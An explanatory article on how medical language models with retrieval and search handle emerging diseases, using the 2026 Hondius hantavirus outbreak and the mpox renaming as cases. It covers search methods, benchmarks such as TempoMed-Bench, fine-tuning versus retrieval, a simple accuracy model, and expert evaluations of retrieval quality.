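# Medical language models with search and retrieval: reliability on emerging diseases

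## How medical language models look things up, and why new diseases test them

A large language model is a program that generates text, trained on a very large collection of writing. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The collection includes medical writing, so even a general-purpose model can answer questions about drug doses or rashes. Many medical products add a search step that gives the model relevant documents before it answers. When a disease is only weeks old, the quality of the answer depends almost entirely on that search.

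A model's stored knowledge is what it can say from training alone, and a closed-book answer uses only that knowledge. Training spreads traces of millions of texts across the same parameters, and these traces carry no date and no dependable record of their source.

Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training text. Developers usually release a model some months after its cutoff, and people use it for months more, so a gap of a year between cutoff and question is not unusual. An outbreak that starts in that gap is missing from the model's stored knowledge, so rewording the question does not help. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine*. They list static training data first among five limits on models in medicine and regard looking things up as a promising remedy.

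### What changes during an outbreak

The UK government's guidance page *Emerging infections* (2018, last updated August 2025) defines an emerging infectious disease as either a newly recognised disease or a known one whose reported incidence within the past 20 years is rising, or threatens to rise, in a specific place or population.

Known viruses that turn up in new places matter more for language models than one might expect. A model has no stored knowledge of a wholly unknown virus, but it has plenty about a known one. Most of that knowledge is still correct and some is not, and the model's answer reads just as fluently either way.

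In the cruise ship outbreak of spring 2026, an old virus appeared somewhere new. Andes virus is a hantavirus, one of a group that people mostly catch from rodents, and researchers had known of it since the 1990s. According to slides from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026), the United Kingdom notified the agency on 2 May of a cluster of severe acute respiratory illness aboard the MV Hondius, which reached Cabo Verde that day with 147 passengers and crew from 23 countries. Laboratories confirmed a hantavirus the same day and Andes virus on 6 May. Because the disease had three names in five days, the words needed to search for it changed between 3 May and 7 May.

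The case definition, the rule for who counts as a case, came next. In a notice with data up to 8 May, WHO (2026) defined a probable case as someone who had matching symptoms, had been evaluated by a health professional, had a known link to a confirmed or probable case, and had not yet been tested. A confirmed case needed a laboratory result from either RT-PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material, or serology, which detects antibodies.

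The explanation of how people caught the virus also changed. By late May, WHO (2026) had ruled out exposure in Chile because the first patient fell ill too long after visiting, and the evidence suggested that the virus had spread from person to person on board. In June, Outbreak Observatory (2026) still listed no vaccine or specific treatment, only supportive care for lung, heart and kidney complications. If there had been a vaccine, there would also have been rules about who could have it, and such rules change quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries opened vaccination to one age group or occupation after another, in different orders.

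Risk also depends on where the doctor is. A fever was more worrying in a clinic that had just seen a returning passenger than in a town without any. One patient fell ill on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, after leaving the ship. The fatality ratio was also sensitive to small changes in the count. WHO (2026) counted 13 cases and three deaths as of 2 July, a ratio of 23%, but one more death would have made it 31% and one fewer 15%.

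### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks a medical language model about a former Hondius passenger on 20 May 2026. The passenger, a suspected case, tested negative for Andes virus ten days ago but woke up today with a fever. The doctor wants to know whether the passenger could still have the virus.

The WHO notice of 8 May has a rule for this. A suspected case who tests negative becomes a "non-case". A footnote adds that a non-case who develops symptoms after the negative test should be tested again if they are still within the maximum incubation period since their last exposure. So her negative test does not rule out infection, at least until that period ends. A model with a training cutoff in, say, December 2025 would not have seen the rule. Its closed-book answer might include sensible points about hantaviruses and even advice to test again, but it would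 be a guess about this outbreak.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection, called the corpus, and gives them to the model before it answers. Yang and colleagues describe the simplest version as a pipeline that indexes the documents, retrieves passages and generates an answer.

Someone must first choose the corpus that the model searches, and a corpus of textbooks would not help it answer the Hondius question. Among the studies in Yang and colleagues' review, 90 used biomedical literature, 68 clinical guidelines, 39 online information and 31 textbooks.

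Software then splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, because whole documents would give the model too much irrelevant text. A split can separate a rule from its exception. The WHO notice defines a patient who tests negative as a non-case, but gives an exception in a footnote on a separate line. If the split falls between the two, a system that fetches only the first passage may well give the wrong answer with a genuine WHO citation. Designers often let neighbouring passages overlap to make this less common.

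The next job is an index, so that the system can find passages quickly. There are two main ways to build one.

The older search method matches words. Its usual formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of passages in the corpus divided by the number that contain the word. In a corpus of a million passages, if "Hondius" occurs in 200, its weight is about ln(5,000), or 8.5. If "fever" occurs in 100,000, its weight is about ln(10), or 2.3. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long passages score lower. BM25 is good at matching exact names but poor at matching synonyms. For example, a report from 2 May about a "severe acute respiratory illness" shares few words with a question about Andes virus.

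The newer way uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more, that stands for the meaning of a piece of text. A separate and usually smaller model computes one list for every passage and one for the question, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The system then treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between them. For a question q and a passage d, the usual score is

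cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q · d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖q‖ is the length of the arrow q. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated. "Raised temperature" can match "fever" this way even though they share no words. But the embedding model has its own training cutoff. Before May 2026, "Hondius" was the name of a ship and a Flemish mapmaker, so nothing in the training data of a 2025 embedding model would place it near hantavirus.

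Yang and colleagues report that, of the studies that stated their method, 84% relied on embeddings alone, 5% on words alone and 11% on both. That preference is slightly odd for new diseases, where an exact name is often the best clue. They also note that developers have trained most embedding models mainly on English, which can lower accuracy on local guidelines in other languages. WHO was investigating the source of the Hondius outbreak with authorities in Argentina and Chile, so some of the earliest documents were probably in Spanish.

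The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the best few, perhaps five. Some systems add a second, slower model that rescores each candidate against the question. Researchers judge this stage by how often the right passage ranks near the top. Unless the designers set a minimum score, the system returns its top passages even when the corpus contains no answer. If the hospital last refreshed its index in April, those passages would be about hantaviruses in earlier years, and nothing would flag that the answer was missing.

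Finally, the system adds the chosen passages to the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the doctor's question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model then generates its answer word by word. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the knowledge stored in them can still mix with the retrieved text. The model often generates the reference numbers in the same way as the rest of the answer.

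When the lookup works, the index dates from after 8 May, one passage contains both the rule and its footnote, and that passage ranks in the top five. The doctor then reads that the patient needs another test.

### Web search and agents

A search-enabled model writes a query, such as "Hondius Andes virus negative test new symptoms", sends it to a web search engine, and receives a list of results and the text of some of the pages. It therefore does not depend on a corpus prepared in advance. The passages then go into the prompt and the model writes its answer after them, much as in RAG.

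A web search can find very recent documents. On 20 May it could turn up the WHO notices of 8 and 13 May, even if no hospital librarian had heard of either. But nobody has vetted the pages it searches. The few top results may include news stories, travel forums and pages that copy an older notice, and the search engine ranks them by criteria that the medical designer neither sets nor sees. A model that has no stored knowledge of the outbreak can only search with the words in the question, so if the doctor leaves out the ship's name, the results may be about hantavirus in general.

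An agent is a model that decides which tools to use, and in how many steps, before it answers. *Retrieval-augmented generation and agentic AI in healthcare* (Zhu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical systems have progressed from basic RAG towards agents that combine outside knowledge with repeated rounds of reasoning and tool use.

For the feverish passenger, the first search brings up the WHO rule, which depends on the maximum incubation period. The doctor never asked about that period, and the passage with the rule may not give it. An agent can run a second search for it and work out from the date of the last exposure whether the passenger is still within that period. A third search might check whether the national health authority has stricter instructions than WHO, or whether a newer notice has replaced the one of 8 May. If the searches find no reliable evidence, the agent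 can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or reports that the evidence is missing.

Working in several steps also creates more opportunities for error. If the second step retrieved an incubation period for the wrong hantavirus, the calculation in the third would be wrong, and the doctor sees only the final result unless the product displays the intermediate steps. Zhu and colleagues still list irrelevant retrieved text, factual inconsistency and the difficulty of verification among the obstacles to routine use.

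These designs overlap in practice. A product may search both a licensed medical library and the open web, and the same model may run one search for an easy question and ten for a hard one.

### What clinicians ask

Doctors already use such systems on a large scale. OpenEvidence is a web-based tool that answers clinical questions in ordinary language. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls it a search engine, not an "answer engine", and says it gives sources for every query (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied its use in *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, which the medical journal JAMA published on 15 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives the totals: 952,008 verified US clinicians sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026.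 Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period.

The researchers had a language model sort questions by purpose and topic, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The model sorted 38.8 million questions, according to *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) from the Austrian medical news site Gesund.at. Among physicians' questions, 33.1% were about treatment and management, 14.1% about drug information and only 13.9% about diagnosis. In *OpenEvidence*, the Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) concludes from this that the reliability of these tools for choosing a treatment or dose remains largely unknown, because most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis or exam questions.

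Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Part of that 88% may be an artefact, since an emergency doctor's question about a heart attack is arguably about emergency medicine. Even 35% is high, though, and doctors are less likely to notice a wrong answer outside their own field. The percentages do not isolate questions about outbreaks, but it seems a fair guess that most doctors who ask about a new virus are outside their specialty, because few have a specialty that covers it yet.

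Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, the company it describes, as both Jeannot and Nonalgorithmic point out, although researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal funding. The journal also has a tie to the company. Fierce Healthcare, in *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*, reported that the JAMA Network agreed to supply the platform with content from 13 journals. The study counted and sorted questions, and did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did any better. These interests would be a serious concern if it had claimed that the answers were good.

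## The argument that outside sources cure out-of-date knowledge

Developers who add search to a medical model mostly argue that medicine keeps changing after the model's training cutoff, so the model should look up what it missed. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version of this argument, which is that retrieval can supply current text from trusted sources, reduce invented answers and show the reader where a claim came from. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), a developer's account of its own product, goes further and describes retrieval as most useful for emerging topics and recently changed guidance, where stored knowledge plateaus.

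The argument sounds obvious, perhaps because people usually leave out most of its steps. In full it has six premises:

1. The model's stored knowledge is out of date.
2. Correct, current text exists somewhere the system can search.
3. The system finds that text.
4. The system can tell it from bad text.
5. The model uses it properly in the answer.
6. The reader can check the result.

If all six hold, the doctor gets a current answer and can see that it is current. If one fails, the result depends on which one. In the case of the feverish Hondius passenger on 20 May 2026, a search would add only delay and some risk of confusion if the model already knew the WHO rule on retesting. If WHO had not yet written a rule, no search could find one, and the best answer would be that nobody has published one. If the rule existed but the search missed it, the model would fall back on stored knowledge,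 often without any sign of this in its answer.

The remaining failures are harder to notice. The search might return the WHO notice along with a forum post saying that one negative test is enough, and the model might follow the post. Or the model might follow the notice but miss the footnote. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests for this kind of failure by giving models an old recommendation along with the evidence that revised it. A doctor who has no time to open the notice is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

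The steps of finding, judging, using and checking all have to work again for every question. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work for only about 66% of questions.

### How out of date stored knowledge is

Few dispute that stored knowledge goes out of date, but the extent is hard to measure. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* using TempoMed-Bench, a test built from revisions of clinical guidelines.

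The researchers started with 23,195 articles labelled as guidelines in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. A language model picked out those issued by a professional society, then traced earlier versions by the same society on the same topic, which gave 3,411 guideline histories. Where the full texts were available, a model compared the newest version with each older one, and a second model removed pairs that did not address exactly the same clinical decision. This left 721 changes, each of which became a multiple-choice question with five options: the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

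One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver. She is not obese under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, because her index is below 25, but she has clinical obesity under the 2024 guideline, because her waist now counts too. The researchers tested knowledge of older guidance by changing only the year in the question.

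GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. GPT-4.1 did about as well. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, chose the current recommendation 54.9% of the time and the superseded one 25.3%. GPT-4o chose the current recommendation only 45.0% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to 36.7% of the questions and chose the superseded recommendation 7.6% of the time, less often than any other model.

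Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidance appears less often in training text than guidance that other papers have cited for years. If so, the cutoff date makes a model's knowledge look more current than it is, since the training text may contain very little about guidelines published in the last months before the cutoff.

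The gradual decline also means that models correctly answered some questions about guidelines newer than their training. This can happen because guidelines often follow trials published years earlier, and because models can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Neither would help much with an outbreak, because no trial came before the WHO rule on retesting Hondius passengers. So the premise that stored knowledge is out of date probably holds better for a new disease than for the average guideline.

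When a question asked for a superseded recommendation, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. In a further test, the researchers asked whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched its answers at the right year in fewer than 4% of cases. Such errors matter when a doctor has to judge an old treatment decision by the guidelines of its time. They also suggest that models often store a recommendation without a reliable date.

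Guan and colleagues then added search in two ways. They connected a model to ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and they used Biomni, a ready-made biomedical agent.

| Model | Search | Accuracy on current guidance (%) | Accuracy on superseded guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
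| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The figures without search are higher here than in the first test, and the paper does not explain why. A change in scoring is a likely reason, because excluding invalid and "I don't know" responses from the first test gives 78.1% for GPT-4.1 and 79.8% for GPT-5.

Search helped most with superseded guidance, which the models knew least about. On current guidance, GPT-5 gained 5.6 points with one set of tools and lost 3.2 with the other, so we can infer rather little about a product from the fact that it has search. In one failure the researchers examined, about follow-up after treatment for a stomach or bowel tumour, the system found the correct guideline but the model still answered wrongly. The researchers blame conflicting web search results in the same prompt.

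The test has limits. Language models wrote and checked the questions. Each question also names the society and year, which makes searching easier than it would be for a doctor in a hurry. Models newer than GPT-5 may use search better.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and editing

Developers can also update the model itself. Full retraining means repeating the original training with newer text. For a large model this takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing, so companies do it to produce a new generation of models, not to respond to an outbreak. Two months after the first notification from the Hondius, WHO may already have counted most of the cases. Even a retrained model might have learned very little from guidance that recent.

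Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. Editing targets single facts. Some editing methods change the parameters that seem to hold a fact, and others attach a small memory that is used when a question matches it. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Memorization* that editing is appealing because a developer can correct a fact without full retraining, but that a medical model must also apply the new fact in situations the edit did not mention.

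In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning, editing and retrieval on the same updates. They took 283 treatment comparisons from cancer studies published from 2025 onwards and fed them to five small models in 48 weekly batches. A typical update states that one drug combination is inferior to another for a certain cancer. The researchers then asked the models about each comparison directly, with different wording and in reverse order. They also asked open questions, including some that requested a treatment recommendation without mentioning the comparison.

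Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 49 points on the direct question, 36 on the paraphrase and 19 on the reversed comparison, but by almost nothing on open questions. The models could repeat that treatment A was inferior to B but fail to use this when recommending a treatment. As new batches came in, they also lost much of their gain on earlier updates, typically 20 to 30 points. Better training material may help somewhat. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, turned the same guideline updates into four question formats and found that the format affected how well the updates lasted and carried over to other tests.

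Editing the parameters directly was the riskiest method. MEMIT, one such technique, raised scores on the direct question by 21 points, while another, AlphaEdit, lowered them by 9. Both damaged neighbouring knowledge, and in one model scores on unrelated cancer facts fell by as much as 56 points. Methods with an attached memory did far less damage, but most of them failed on open questions too. Editing is also poorly suited to guideline revisions. *MedREK* (2025) points out that a revision often changes several related facts at once, while most medical editing methods change one at a time.

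Retrieval left the models intact and cost almost nothing per update, but it didn't help much. Retrieval by word matching added 11 points on direct questions and roughly zero on everything else. The right study summary was among the top three results for about 40% of direct questions. It was never there for requests to recommend a treatment, because those named the disease and not the drugs. Retrieval can evidently help these models a great deal if it finds the right summary. When the researchers gave the models that summary, scores on treatment requests rose by 36 to 47 points, far more than with any other method.

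Thede and colleagues did not test full retraining, so its row in this rough comparison rests on how developers usually work.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Weeks to months | Very high | The answer has no dependable link to a source |
| Fine-tuning | Minutes to days, depending on the model | Moderate, plus tests for forgetting | The developer knows the new examples, but the reader sees no source |
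| Editing | Seconds to minutes per fact | Low, plus tests for damage elsewhere | The developer can log each edit, but the reader sees no source |
| Retrieval | As soon as the index includes the document | Low per update, slightly more per question | The reader can open the document and see its date |

For an outbreak, speed and traceability are probably the deciding reasons to choose retrieval over fine-tuning. Retrieval is also easy to reverse. When WHO replaces a case definition, a hospital can remove the old notice from its index the same day. A fine-tuned model would need another round of training, and it would be hard to prove that it no longer used the old definition.

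The choice between training and retrieval is less clear for settled medicine. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared the two on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Replacing a small general model with a version trained on medicine raised accuracy by 6.8 points, while retrieval from a textbook-style corpus brought no significant gain. A developer can also combine them, using training for the stable part of medicine and search for the part that changes.

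### A simple model of the gain

A little algebra shows why retrieval can do so well in one setting and so badly in another. The model below is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Let

- c be the model's closed-book accuracy,
- h the chance that the system finds a correct passage,
- u the chance of a right answer given that passage,
- w the chance that the system finds a wrong passage instead,
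- m the chance that the model adopts the wrong passage.

With a correct passage, the model is right with probability u. With a wrong one, it either adopts the error or resists and falls back on its stored knowledge, which is right with probability c. In the remaining cases the search finds nothing useful and the model falls back on c as well. So

accuracy with retrieval = hu + w(1 − m)c + (1 − h − w)c

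Subtracting c gives

gain = h(u − c) − wmc

The first term is the gain from correct passages, and the second is the loss from wrong ones. Wrong passages can reduce the number of correct answers only on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

For a new disease, suppose c = 0.2, h = 0.6, u = 0.8, w = 0.2 and m = 0.7. Correct passages add 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36 to accuracy, and wrong ones subtract 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.028. Accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.53, even though most wrong passages mislead the model.

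For a familiar disease, let c = 0.95, u = 0.96 and m = 0.3, with the same search engine. Correct passages now add only 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, because the model was already accurate without them. Wrong passages subtract 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.057. Accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.90, so the error rate doubles even though this model is much harder to mislead.

Retrieval helps when closed-book accuracy is below the break-even point, c = hu/(h + wm), where the gain is zero. This point is about 0.65 with the values for the new disease and about 0.87 with those for the familiar disease.

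### Do real systems behave this way?

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, tested two models on five sets of exam-style questions and found that retrieval tended to help where a model scored lower without it and hurt where it scored higher. With 32 retrieved passages, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.6% to 18.0% on the hardest set and from 52.8% to 62.0% on another, but fell from 67.2% to 63.6% on a third. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gained a little on the hardest set but lost accuracy on all three sets where it had scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. The pattern did not always hold. With 16 passages, Llama got worse on one set and better on another that it already knew more about.

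The same researchers had 18 medical experts examine each stage for 200 other questions. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages was. GPT-4o cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, GPT-4o gained up to 6.6 points on the hardest exam set but still nothing on the three easy ones, where better search could add little because the model could already answer the questions.

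As for m, *ClashEval* (2024) reports that when six leading models of the time had a correct answer but were given wrong retrieved content, they adopted the wrong content more than 60% of the time. They did this more often when they were less confident, so m is probably higher for new diseases than for old ones. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because the models have little correct knowledge of new diseases to overwrite.

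A correct passage does not guarantee a correct answer. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) chose 100 biomedical research questions for which every search method had found relevant text. One model of 70 billion parameters scored 41% without retrieved text and 66% with passages found by word matching, but another of similar size slipped from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the first model's score fell to 26%, well below its score without retrieval. The simple model treats h and u as separate, but this result suggests that they are not. A system that fetches more passages is more likely to include the right one (raising h), but the language model may then be less able to use it (lowering u).

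Other evidence is more favourable. *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that put the odds ratio for retrieval at 1.35. A model that gets half its answers right would rise to about 57%. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on 512 questions about medical knowledge that had changed. Adding just one search result, the top abstract from the medical database PubMed, raised F1 scores by 3 to 16 points for all five models. F1 accounts for both missed and false answers, and no model scored above 43 out of 100.

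Most of the negative results come from exam questions about established medicine, where c is high and retrieval can help least. They are a good reason not to run a search for every question, but weak evidence against searching when a disease is absent from the model's training data. The positive results may not apply to new diseases either, since h may be much lower when few documents exist.

An obvious remedy is to let the model search only when it needs to, or to let it overrule a passage that looks wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain why a fixed rule cannot do this well. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a share π of retrieved texts is right, a rule such as "always follow the text" scores

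S(π) = πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0)

where S(1) is its average score on right texts and S(0) its average on wrong ones. This is a straight line. A rule that scores 0.7 on right texts and −0.7 on wrong ones breaks even when half the texts are right, and no amount of tuning makes it good at both ends. Pham Van and Tran's own system therefore combines an estimate of π with a confidence level for each thing the model claims to know. On general knowledge questions it beat the fixed rules. But where the model lacked the knowledge, the advantage vanished, as their theory predicts. On a new disease, then, a model cannot use its memory to referee between a good source and a bad one.

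### Why a cited error may be worse than "I don't know"

Accuracy counts a wrong answer and an abstention the same, but they are very different for a doctor. In the invented example of the new disease, retrieval raised accuracy to 53%, which leaves 47% of answers wrong. In 14% of all cases, the model bases its answer on a wrong passage (wm), and in another 12% it answers wrongly despite having a correct passage, h(1 − u). So about a quarter of all answers could be wrong but carry a citation.

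Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A system should then answer only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much. If an error does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good, a system that is right 53% of the time and cannot tell which of its answers are right does worse than one that always abstains.

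The TempoMed results give a more realistic example. GPT-5 was right far more often than GPT-4o, but it also chose a wrong option about twice as often (17.9% of the time against 9.3%). If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, and invalid responses count as zero, the two models score almost the same.

A citation can make an error more harmful. A doctor who is told that the model has no reliable information on this outbreak will probably ring the public health authority. But if the answer is that the Hondius passenger needs no further test, with a genuine link to the WHO notice but no mention of its footnote on retesting, the doctor may well check no further, and a patient who could be infectious goes without a test.

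A citation can also make an error easier to catch than one without a source, because anyone who opens the notice can find the footnote. Whether the citation makes matters worse therefore depends largely on how often doctors open the link. A busy doctor asking about a disease outside their own field may not open it very often.

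## Finding the right document about a new disease

Whether a search finds the right passage about a new disease depends partly on when the hospital last updated its index and what people currently call the disease. Monkeypox, for example, was renamed during the 2022 outbreak.

### A disease with two names

Monkeypox is a viral disease that for decades occurred mainly in the rainforests of Central and West Africa. In August 2022, as the virus spread worldwide, experts convened by WHO renamed its main branches, or clades. The Congo Basin clade became clade I and the West African clade became clade II, with subclades IIa and IIb. On 28 November WHO renamed the disease "mpox". The old name had attracted racist and stigmatising language, according to *WHO recommends new name for monkeypox disease* (2022), an announcement from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. WHO planned to use both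 names for a year because experts feared that changing the name during a global outbreak would cause confusion, as UN News' *WHO recommends new name for monkeypox* reported.

Most doctors can learn a new name within a year, but old documents still use the old one. A guideline from 2019 contains only "monkeypox", one from 2023 probably contains both names, and one from 2025 may contain only "mpox". If a doctor types "monkeypox" out of habit, a system that matches words will rank the older guidelines higher and may miss the newest one.

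The clade names are even harder to match, because "Congo Basin clade" and "clade I" share only the word "clade". Some word-matching systems also discard very common words such as "I" before they search, so a search for "clade I" becomes a search for "clade" and matches documents about clade II just as well.

An embedding model trained before November 2022 would have the same trouble with "mpox" as a 2025 model would have with "Hondius". It would have to work from fragments of the word, and "pox" could just as easily lead to documents about smallpox or chickenpox.

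*BioHarness* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a search for a gene. The query used AGTIL, an outdated name for the gene now called ASIP. The embedding search returned unrelated genes and fragments of gene names, and retrying did not help. The system found the right gene only after it looked up the old name in a database of identifiers.

### Other ways to miss the current page

Sometimes the right document is not in the corpus. The first case definition in an outbreak usually appears as a notice on a health agency's website, while a journal article takes weeks or months to write, review and publish. Kim and colleagues gave their system PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, 18 textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of short clinical articles. Their copy of PubMed held 23.9 million articles, but a copy of that size from October 2022 would still have had almost nothing under the name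 mpox.

A document can also be in the library but not in the index. Health agencies often revise a page without changing its address. Unless the hospital's software fetches the page again and indexes the new text, the system answers from the old version and links to the new one. A doctor who opens the link will find guidance that doesn't match the answer.

Splitting documents into passages can also separate a statement from its date. A page from 2022 might mention "the current outbreak" but give the date only at the top, which ends up in another passage. To a reader two years later, the statement would seem to describe a different outbreak. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) kept some of the context by attaching the section headings to every StatPearls paragraph in its corpus. A designer could attach the date and any conditions in the same way.

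Older pages have an advantage on the open web because search engines generally treat links from other sites as a sign of quality. A monkeypox page from July 2022 has had years to collect links that a notice published this morning lacks. Search engines favour recent pages for some queries, so the notice may still rank higher, but a higher rank does not establish that a page is trustworthy.

### Precision and recall

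Researchers usually measure a search with two numbers. Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages in the corpus that appear in the top k:

precision at k = relevant passages in the top k / k

recall at k = relevant passages in the top k / relevant passages in the corpus

Suppose a nurse asks how long a patient with mpox should isolate, and the corpus has four relevant passages of current guidance. The ranking below is invented.

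| Rank | Passage | Current guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monkeypox guidance on isolation, 2022 | No |
| 2 | Copy of the same guidance on a hospital website | No |
| 3 | News summary of monkeypox advice, 2022 | No |
| 4 | Mpox guidance on isolation, 2024 | Yes |
| 5 | Review of Congo Basin monkeypox, 2019 | No |
| 6 | Monkeypox leaflet for patients, 2022 | No |
| 7 | Mpox guidance on severe illness, 2024 | Yes |
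| 8 | Textbook chapter on monkeypox, 2018 | No |
| 9 | Mpox guidance on children, 2024 | Yes |
| 10 | Monkeypox questions and answers, 2022 | No |

The top five include one current passage, so precision at 5 is 1/5, or 20%, and recall at 5 is 1/4, or 25%. The top ten include three, so precision at 10 is 30% and recall at 10 is 75%. A system that keeps five passages would give the model the basic rule on isolation but miss the guidance on severe illness and on children.

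These figures count only current guidance as relevant. If the evaluator counted every passage about isolating patients with this disease, whatever its date, most of the list would qualify and the search would look excellent. We can therefore learn very little about retrieval for new diseases from a test that ignores dates.

Precision can be low even when the search works perfectly. In the first days of an outbreak, the corpus may contain only one relevant passage, in which case precision at 5 cannot exceed 20%. Recall is probably the better measure at that stage.

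An obvious response is to fetch more passages or give the model whole documents. Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026), in *EpiLens*, tested this on papers about outbreaks. Their system searches within each of 2,297 papers and labels it by place, type of paper, type of data and whether other researchers can get the data. One annotator labelled 214 of the papers by hand for comparison. The score for each paper was the number of labels that the system and the annotator shared, divided by the number that either used.

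On the data access label, the system scored 0.539 with 15 well-chosen passages, 0.412 with 15 random ones and 0.410 with the whole text. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.472, which is better than the model did with random passages or the whole text. Choosing the passages made little difference on the other three labels. A statement about data access is often a single sentence in a long paper. An exception to an isolation rule is much the same, so good selection probably matters for outbreak guidance too. These results come from a fairly small model run on the researchers' own hardware. On a subset of 122 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.778 on the data access label with selected passages.

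### What 18 experts found at each stage

The most detailed evidence on medical retrieval comes from Kim and colleagues, who had 18 medical experts make 80,502 judgements. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked on a consultation website and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. Much stronger models now exist.

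For each question, the researchers had a list of must-have statements that a good answer should contain. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements, a stricter test than being on the right topic. Of the top 16 passages, 22% were relevant overall, with 28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions. Long case histories seem to make relevant passages harder to find. The experts also measured coverage, the share of must-have statements that at least one retrieved passage supported, which was 33%. They used coverage instead of recall because nobody can count every relevant passage among millions of documents.

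Newer language models would not change these retrieval figures. A separate embedding model, MedCPT, searched with the user's question as typed, so any language model would have received the same 16 passages. The next stages depend on the language model.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
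| Change in answers free of factual errors | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Change in answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Change in must-have statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

The last three rows compare answers with retrieval to answers without it. With 200 questions, a change of 6 points is 12 answers and a change of 1 point is two, so Llama's loss of accuracy is too small to support a strong conclusion. The experts also agreed only moderately on what counted as a factual error.

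When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, against 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o (97.1% against 95.2%). When the search had found nothing to support a must-have statement, Llama covered that statement 44.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% when it answered without retrieval. In the simple model of the gain, a language model falls back on its stored knowledge when the search finds nothing useful, but here the irrelevant passages seem to have kept Llama from using some of that knowledge.

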